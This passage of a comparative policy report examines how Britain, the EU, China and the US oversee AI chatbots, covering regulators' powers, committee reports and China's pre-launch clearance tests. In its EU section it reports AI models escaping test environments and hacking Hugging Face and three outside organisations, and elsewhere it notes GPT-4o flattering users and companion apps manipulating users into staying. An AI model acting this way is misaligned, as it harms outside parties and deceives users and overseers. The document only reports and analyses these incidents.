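| Body | Who pays for it | Who can dismiss its heads | What it can do about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Mainly the industries it regulates, through fees | A minister, but only on grounds such as misconduct or unfitness | Demand information, investigate and fine services that the Online Safety Act covers |
| ICO | Mainly organisations that handle personal data, through fees | The King, if both Houses of Parliament ask | Demand information and technical reports, and penalise misuse of personal data |
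| Equality and Human Rights Commission | The government | A minister who considers a commissioner unable, unfit or unwilling to do the job | Gather evidence and act on unlawful discrimination |
| AI Security Institute | The government | It belongs to a government department and has no independence in law | Test models that companies choose to share |

A recent data protection law lets the ICO demand technical reports and compel witnesses. An outside expert writes the report and the company pays for it, so the ICO can examine how a model works without employing a specialist in every kind of system. Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to a service, which is important when the operator has no British staff or assets. As of February, it had not yet tried this. Ofcom estimated that the Act covered about 150,000 services before any new chatbots were added.

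Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer who compared AI with medicines, asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. None could. Companies must consult the ICO about some risky uses of personal data, but the ICO has no veto.

Stephenson also pointed out that the quality of oversight varied by field. Health care has strong regulators that her commission can work with. Social security has weaker oversight, and she cited the tax authority's use of AI to look for parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, the parents had not left permanently.

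### Two committees ask for more

The committee that held the hearing has members from both Houses of Parliament. It took evidence at ten sessions and published its report, also called *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), in September 2026. The committee found that the law was patchy, that no single body coordinated the regulators, and that developers could pass too much liability to the businesses using their models.

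The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. The public could take any concern about AI to the regulator, which would also monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). AI systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. The regulator could also take systems off the market (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The committee proposed an outright ban on some uses of AI and on developing very powerful systems that could escape human control and cause widespread harm.

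*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrates on frontier models and identifies ten gaps in the British arrangements. Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. Public bodies have no legal right to examine a model, and there is no power to stop a deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents, submit evidence of safety before release or let outsiders verify their claims. The committee also found weak controls on the models companies use internally and on releases they cannot reverse, such as open-weight models. It found poor remedies for victims and too little protection for whistleblowers.

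The committee wants to protect the AI Security Institute's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talented staff. It also says that the institute is not a regulator. Both are reasons to give any compulsory powers to a separate body. AI companies may show more to a tester that cannot fine them, just as American pilots were franker with NASA than with the aviation regulator. But a company with something to hide can refuse to cooperate with the institute, so the separate regulator would need its own right to see the model.

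The two committees would therefore start with different problems. The human rights committee worries about workers whom software has flagged for dismissal, and wants one office where they can complain. The business committee worries about a model escaping its test environment, and wants someone to have the power to stop it. A new body could do both jobs, but it would need different staff for each, and neither job is mainly about people's attachment to chatbots.

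The business committee lists five approaches and thinks all of them may be necessary, because each has limits on its own. Some would help a lonely person who has come to depend on a chatbot much more than others.

| Approach | What it could do about emotional dependence |
|---|---|
| Targeted laws against known risks | Require breaks or age checks, once legislators have recognised the problem |
| A legal duty on developers to prevent harm | Cover dependence without a special rule, if the law counts it as harm |
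| Digital rights, with remedies | Let the user complain or seek compensation afterwards |
| Criminal penalties for misusing models | Very little, because the user has not misused anything |
| International cooperation and a convention on AI safety | Little directly, though it could help Britain influence foreign developers |

The duty to prevent harm looks the most useful here, because Parliament would not have to foresee every new kind of product. The Online Safety Act missed standalone chatbots because it listed the types of service it covered. But a broad duty leaves companies unsure what they must prevent, and Parliament would still have to decide how much dependence is acceptable in a product that also comforts people.

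### The government's response and the case for sector regulators

Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness expected the planned bill to do little about systems like ChatGPT because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

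In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Burnham sounded more worried on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that the AI Security Institute had warned him that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The business committee's Liam Byrne, who published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), thought the principles echoed his committee's report, and they do cover several of the report's ten gaps. But Burnham presented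 them as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and none requires a new British regulator.

Ministers have good reasons to hesitate before creating a new authority. Ofcom already has AI specialists, experience of investigating technology companies and the power to issue large fines. Giving it responsibility for standalone chatbots takes one section of an Act and a set of regulations. A new authority would need its own law, staff and rules, and would have to settle its boundaries with at least 13 other regulators. Ofcom told the committee that any coordinating body Parliament created should delegate matters to the regulators that already understood them.

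Holmes (2026) proposes something similar in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*. His AI Authority would coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks that affect the whole system. He cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator, though they may expect it to do more than coordinate.

An authority of this kind might have noticed the problem with standalone chatbots soon after Ofcom's letter of November 2024, but it could not have closed the gap, because only Parliament could extend the Act. It also would not have given anyone the right to examine how xAI trained Grok. To create that right, Britain would need to give legal powers over models either to the AI Security Institute or to a regulator that could draw on the institute's advice. Companies might be less open with the institute if it had those powers.

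## The European Union: a central AI Office beside national authorities

Unlike British regulators, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has power over how companies develop AI models. Authorities in the 27 member states oversee most uses of AI. The Office and these authorities enforce the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 but takes effect in stages. In July 2026 an amending law also put the Office in charge of overseeing the best-known chatbots.

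### Who is responsible for which part of a chatbot

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and designed it to regulate AI according to how it is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and many medical devices. A company that sells hiring software, for example, will have to check its data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can overrule the result. Most other uses carry few duties, though since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to a machine.

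Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act's *Article 88* gives the Commission sole power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

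The table traces ChatGPT and some products that other companies might build on the same model.

| Part of the system | Who oversees it | When the main rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | AI Office | Now |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's own service | AI Office | Now, though they are light |
| Hiring software that a Munich company builds on the model | German authority | December 2027 |
| A Lyon employer that uses the software | French authority | December 2027 |
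| A diagnostic tool that another company builds on the model | Usually an approved testing body before sale, then a national authority | August 2028 for the AI rules; medical device law applies now |
| Personal data in any of these | Data protection authorities | Now |

An employer could also ask ordinary ChatGPT to rank applicants. Using a general tool for this high-risk purpose may give the employer the legal duties of a company that makes hiring software. If the model ranked applicants with foreign names lower, the national authority could stop the employer from using it, but only the AI Office could make OpenAI change the model.

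Wrong answers to everyday questions may not break the Act. If the Ohio man lived in Lyon and ChatGPT misinformed him about ibuprofen, he could complain to the AI Office, but he would have to allege that OpenAI had broken a particular rule.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

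The original EU AI Act already let the AI Office supervise a product if the same company had made both the product and its underlying model. The amended *Article 75* makes that power exclusive and extends it to products and models made by different companies in the same group. It also covers any AI system in a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

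National authorities remain responsible for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, AI in critical infrastructure, and the AI systems of police forces, border agencies and banks. They also oversee independent companies that build on someone else's model. So a small companion app running on a downloaded model falls under a national authority, even if it is more dangerous than ChatGPT.

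The omnibus postponed the rules for hiring and other stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that stand-alone systems already on the market by the new date must comply only if their makers substantially modify them later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, but the exemption may not last long for products that change every few months.

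One part of the omnibus is stricter than the original Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using it and its maker has no adequate safeguards. It applies equally to Grok inside X and to standalone Grok, which Ofcom could not investigate in the same way.

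### The AI Office's powers and resources

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Based on its projected 2026 revenue, OpenAI could be fined up to about $1 billion. The fine for breaking one of the Act's bans can reach 7% of turnover. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

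The omnibus added inspection powers over the chatbots that the AI Office alone supervises. The office's staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question employees. They can also order the company to preserve data and impose daily penalties if it refuses to cooperate. Most of the engineers work in the United States, so demands for documents and access to the model will probably be more useful than visits.

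Companies don't need the office's permission to release a general-purpose model, but the office can order changes because of a risk, before anyone is harmed. It could now ask OpenAI about something like the thumbs-up signal that made GPT-4o flatter its users, though whether it could order a correction is less clear. The code of practice for developers lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks they must assess, but that phrase refers more to large-scale persuasion than to a chatbot that agrees with a lonely person.

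The office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole office had more than 125 in 2025, but many worked on other tasks, such as encouraging businesses to adopt AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office and national authorities.

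The office's money comes from the EU budget, which Parliament and the member governments approve each year. The omnibus provides for "adequate resources" but does not guarantee a sum. The office can recover its costs from companies under its exclusive supervision that break the rules, but fines go into the general EU budget, so imposing more of them does not increase its funding.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The AI Act treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, whose leaders can move the office's director to another job. National governments cannot dismiss the director, and the European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, with a two-thirds majority. The national authorities, by contrast, are legally required to act independently.

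### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests went to more than 30 developers. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and training data, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

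Two incidents that summer posed a harder problem for the office. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

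The AI Office first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. It judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal questions about security, outside testing and model monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, and it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model.

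The law may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could still treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, Europe has the same gap the British business committee found, because a company could do serious damage with a model it had never released.

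### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with the designation, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

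OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to children, elections, public security and users' mental well-being, among other things. These duties go beyond illegal content, so they could cover some of the dependence that Britain's planned rules would miss. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits, publish a register of its adverts and give approved researchers data for studying these risks. This data may make it easier to check whether adverts influence ChatGPT's answers, but the rules do not guarantee access to the training data.

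It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT does not always search the web when someone talks to it. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include the chat function. Britain's online safety law has a similar problem.

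The Commission had already used the DSA against a chatbot in January 2026, when it began investigating X over sexual images from Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the usual maximum for AI models. It also charges the largest services a yearly fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a loss-making company such as OpenAI may pay nothing.

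### Italy moved first

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against chatbots long before the AI Office could. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In February 2023 it ordered the American company behind Replika to stop using Italians' data. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people, but its legal grounds were that the company had no valid basis for processing children's data and no real age check. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

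The Garante next acted against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had explained its use of data more clearly, added an age check and given people a way to object to the use of their data in training.

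In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had not been open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also faulted the company for launching ChatGPT without an age check and for not reporting the data breach to the regulator. OpenAI would also have had to run a six-month publicity campaign.

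The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole order against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. It decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main European establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach, but had one in Ireland by the time the Garante decided on the fine. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum had questioned the size of the fine but called the findings hard to dispute.

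The Garante was even faster with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. In January 2025 it asked the companies behind the service what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data two days after announcing its questions.

Privacy law applies to almost every chatbot because almost all of them process personal data. An authority can halt a service within days without understanding how the model works. But the law offers little protection once a company has a valid legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a working age check. It can still build a character that begs a lonely adult not to leave, or train a model to tell people what they want to hear. The Garante could punish Replika for how it handled children's data, but not simply for making people dependent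 on it.

### Brussels or the national capitals

The Italian case is a good argument for a central regulator. OpenAI opened an office in Ireland and the Italian fine later collapsed, although no court had ruled that OpenAI acted lawfully. A company cannot change its AI Act regulator by opening an office in another member state if the AI Office already supervises its chatbot. Central oversight also lets one team test a model for the whole EU. Malta and Luxembourg could hardly hire such a team, and 27 authorities might reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

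But a national authority is closer to the people who use chatbots. A teacher in Palermo who sees pupils getting strange advice is more likely to contact an Italian body than one in Brussels. If the Italian authority suspects that ChatGPT has broken the AI Act, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. By comparison, the Garante shut ChatGPT out of Italy in ten days. The AI Office does have its own complaint form, and people who work with AI developers can report violations anonymously, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

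Many member states also seem to be behind in setting up national oversight. They were supposed to name a contact point for AI supervision by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026. The delay matters most for hiring software and for companion apps built on other companies' models, because the omnibus left both to national authorities.

Centralising the work has not removed the overlaps. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, other Commission staff supervise it under the DSA, and the Irish data protection authority leads on privacy. Under the omnibus, the two Commission teams are meant to coordinate. But according to its preamble, information from an investigation under one of those laws may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could therefore have some say over whether one Commission team can use the other's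 evidence.

The AI Office's place inside the Commission is a deeper problem. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of enforcing the AI Act, also leads the effort to build up European technology. The office's new scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, will help with testing models but also with "innovation and adoption", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. People who know the industry may write more workable rules, but the Commission might hesitate to restrict a European model that it had helped to promote. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so it has reason to be lenient with American companies too.

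The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because those roles conflicted, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The EU could likewise move the AI Office's enforcement staff into a separate agency, but the omnibus kept them in the Office and gave them more power.

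## China: one lead regulator that clears chatbots before launch

In China, unlike in the EU, a company needs clearance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before releasing most chatbots to the public. The system has been in place since August 2023, long enough to show whether prior approval stifles an industry. But China is a one-party state that censors its media, and the CAC also uses the clearance to control what chatbots tell people about politics.

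### How a company gets clearance

The CAC and six other bodies, including the police and education ministries, issued the basic rules in 2023. They cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal tools. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register. That description is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

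The company first tests its own model or pays a specialist to do it. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with material such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and may ask for changes. It then forwards the application to the national CAC, which can run more tests before adding the service to a public list and giving it a number. Officially this is a filing, not a licence, but a company cannot lawfully launch without completing it. The company must separately file its algorithm with the national CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

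A business that builds an app on a model the CAC has already cleared only has to register with the local office and display the model's name and number in the app. The most demanding check therefore happens once, when the CAC clears the model.

The CAC keeps its powers after launch. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. They can also have the service suspended. After an important update, the company must repeat the safety assessment, which it conducts itself.

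### The test

The current technical standard took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks that a company must test for. The first group covers breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and harm to a person's health, reputation or privacy.

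| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
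| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Suppose a model refuses 291 of 300 forbidden questions. It passes that part, since the minimum is 285. But it also refuses 24 of 300 acceptable questions, when the maximum is 15, so it fails. Its developer loosens the filter and tries again. Now the model refuses only 12 acceptable questions, but it also refuses only 282 forbidden ones, too few to pass. The developer has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, which is harder than making it more cautious.

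With samples this small, luck can affect the result. A model that would refuse 93% of all forbidden questions falls short of the standard, but it would still pass about one time in ten when tested on 300 random questions.

The limit on refusals partly protects users, but it also prevents companies from having their chatbots avoid politics altogether. The questions that a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The chatbot has to answer these without harming the national image, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat the official account.

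The standard is formally a recommendation, and its refusal thresholds appear in an appendix labelled "for reference". But few companies are likely to ignore it, because it was written to support the filing process. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

Flattery is not one of the 31 risks, so the flattering GPT-4o update could probably have passed this test as well as OpenAI's own.

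### How many services have passed, and what it costs them

The CAC had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and features built on cleared models, according to the CAC's notice of recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice does not give the number of failed or abandoned applications, so it can't be used to calculate a pass rate.

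Clearance in Beijing took two months on average by February 2026, after officials began advising applicants one to one, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is much faster than an American drug review, but slow for an industry where a model may be out of date within a year. Other provinces may be slower.

The main burden is probably preparation. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that the regulator wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, many times the minimum in the present standard. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. By December 2025, as Stu Woo reported in the same newspaper, specialised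 agencies were helping companies pass. Large companies can easily afford such help, and small ones can avoid most of the work by building on a model that has already been cleared.

### Rules for artificial companions

The 2023 rules mainly covered content, algorithms and data. They offered little guidance on emotional dependence, as IAPP's *China's new AI rules* points out. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, saw the draft as a significant move beyond censorship towards addressing a wider range of social harms.

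The CAC issued the final version on 10 April 2026, together with the police ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the market regulator. It has applied since 15 July. It covers services that imitate a human personality and offer *continuing* emotional interaction, a condition that the draft lacked. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and education are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

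Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. A provider may not pander excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It must also let them leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to stop them, which would outlaw the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found American apps using to keep users from leaving after they said goodbye. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

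Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion. Providers must identify minors and move them to a restricted version with time limits. In this version, parents can see a summary of the child's use and block particular characters.

A provider must assess the service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must include how long people use the service and how old they are, information that no American authority had about Character.AI before the first deaths. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's health suffers. Providers face a stronger threat from officials, who can suspend the service, and from app stores, which can remove it.

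ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw custom characters from Doubao and Qwen, two of the best-known chatbots, on the day the rules took effect. ByteDance called this a product adjustment. An expert quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) linked the withdrawals to the characters' long memories and assigned personalities. Both companies dropped the whole feature, although the rules exempt characters that only help with work or study.

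Reporters from Beijing Daily tried several companion apps that week. In *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026), they describe two apps that required an identity number before use and three popular ones, Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao, that let new users start without one. When a reporter told a Maoxiang character that he was 13, a warning appeared, but he could close it and keep chatting. Under-age users were already discussing online how to borrow a parent's identity card. Zhumengdao's version for minors had strict limits, including a maximum of 40 minutes of use a day.

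Demand for such apps won't disappear. People's Daily's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren, nearly half of whom said they turned to AI when something troubled them.

These rules deal with dependence more directly than any others described so far. But an app that holds a user's legal name, stores their most intimate conversations and monitors them for extreme emotions is also useful to the police, who can demand records from Chinese companies. A lonely person in China is better protected against the company than one in Britain or America, but much less protected against the state.

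### A large industry behind a wall

China has developed a big AI industry despite requiring prior approval. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that Beijing's leading models alone had 1.439 billion registered users by January 2026, although that figure must count many people more than once. DeepSeek released the model that startled American competitors in January 2025, about 17 months after the rules took effect.

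China's experience does not show that clearance is a light burden for companies. China blocks the main Western chatbots, so its companies compete with each other at home but not with OpenAI or Google. An American licensing system would not normally include such protection. The Chinese rules also exempt research and internal use, so a company can develop its next model while officials examine the current one. *Certified Safe*, by contrast, would require permission before training began.

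The government has also relaxed its control when it wanted growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a "Catch-Up Era" of looser rules, when clearance for chatbots began. Some officials still worry that too much regulation will leave China behind, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). The industry may have grown partly because the regulator chose not to use all its powers, and the regulator could later decide to use them.

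Clearance has not made the models safe in other ways either. A model that has learned to refuse 300 plainly worded questions can still answer the same questions in disguise. *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that testers at the China Media Project easily got DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make drugs and weapons, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests under a common form of this attack, against 8% for American models. The center belongs to a rival government, but its result fits the China Media Project's findings.

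### Refusals and official answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models replied, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

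Some of this behavior might be an unintended result of training on a censored internet. But the Chinese models also censored more when the questions were in English, a language in which they had presumably been trained on many uncensored sources. This suggests that their developers also deliberately trained them to censor, though the study could not observe that directly.

Users may find it harder to recognize a repeated official statement than a refusal. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with accounts set to New York and the language set to simplified Chinese. When questions touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule or China's present leaders, the chatbots repeated official statements word for word. The test was small and didn't measure how often this happened, but it shows that setting an account's location outside China did not prevent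 such answers.

The controls apply to users as well as models. Companies must monitor what people type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. In 2024 the limit was three improper questions in a row or five in a day, according to the Wall Street Journal. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that many AI services must also verify users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card. A user who asks about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square may therefore lose access and leave a record under their own name.

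### The regulator or the political system?

China's censorship of chatbots and the CAC's lack of independence come from the political system rather than from having one lead regulator. The Communist Party used many agencies to censor newspapers, search engines and social networks long before it had rules for chatbots, and a dozen sector regulators for AI would each have enforced the same political line. The CAC is itself the office of a Party commission headed by Xi Jinping. The state funds it, the Party's leaders can replace its director at will, and no independent court or newspaper can make it justify refusing to approve a chatbot.

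Giving one regulator the power to approve chatbots before launch makes China's censorship easier and more thorough. Officials can settle what a chatbot will say about the Party before anyone uses it, and every app built on the same model will then give the same answer. A company whose income depends on the next approval will also censor more than the written rules require, because it can't be sure what the regulator will allow. The same could happen in a democracy if the government wanted to use a licensing office against its critics.

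Medicines regulators have had the power to keep products off the market for decades without becoming censors. But drug trials measure outcomes such as blood pressure or survival, while any test of a chatbot has to judge what it says. A regulator needs much the same tools to make chatbots refuse questions about making poison as to make them refuse questions about Tiananmen: a bank of test questions, a list of forbidden answers and the power to block a launch.

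A democracy that wanted to approve chatbots before launch could differ from China in who writes the list of forbidden answers and who can challenge it. The law could bar the regulator from testing political opinions, make it publish the forbidden categories, and let companies and users appeal to a court. Two of China's rules would need fewer such safeguards, because an inspector can check both without deciding which opinions are acceptable. One forbids obstructing a user who wants to leave, and the other requires a new assessment when a companion app reaches a million users.

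## The United States: proposals for a federal AI agency and who would control it

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI limited the release of its new model at officials' request. Congress had never created an AI regulator or passed a law on approving models, so neither company had a published test to pass. People had been proposing a federal agency for this work for more than three years. A Supreme Court ruling that same month made it likely that the president would control any agency Congress created.

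### From Altman's licence to a list of open questions

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. OpenAI led the market and could have obtained a licence more easily than a start-up, though the agency could also have blocked OpenAI's releases. Two years later Altman told another group of senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By September 2026 he had moved partway back towards his original position. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) lists him with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk among the industry leaders at odds with President Trump, who was resisting calls for more oversight.

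Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a broader case in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He noted that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914, and argued that having several regulators handle AI, each in its own field, is not a national policy. His agency would identify a risk, bring together industry experts and its own to write a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough, and penalise companies that broke it. Such a code could change faster than a statute, but companies would have a large part in writing their own rules.

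The digital agency that MacCarthy wanted could stop an online marketplace from using AI to fix prices, or make a social network assess the danger of AI-generated falsehoods. But it would not regulate AI as such, so it probably could not have asked OpenAI why GPT-4o had begun to flatter people.

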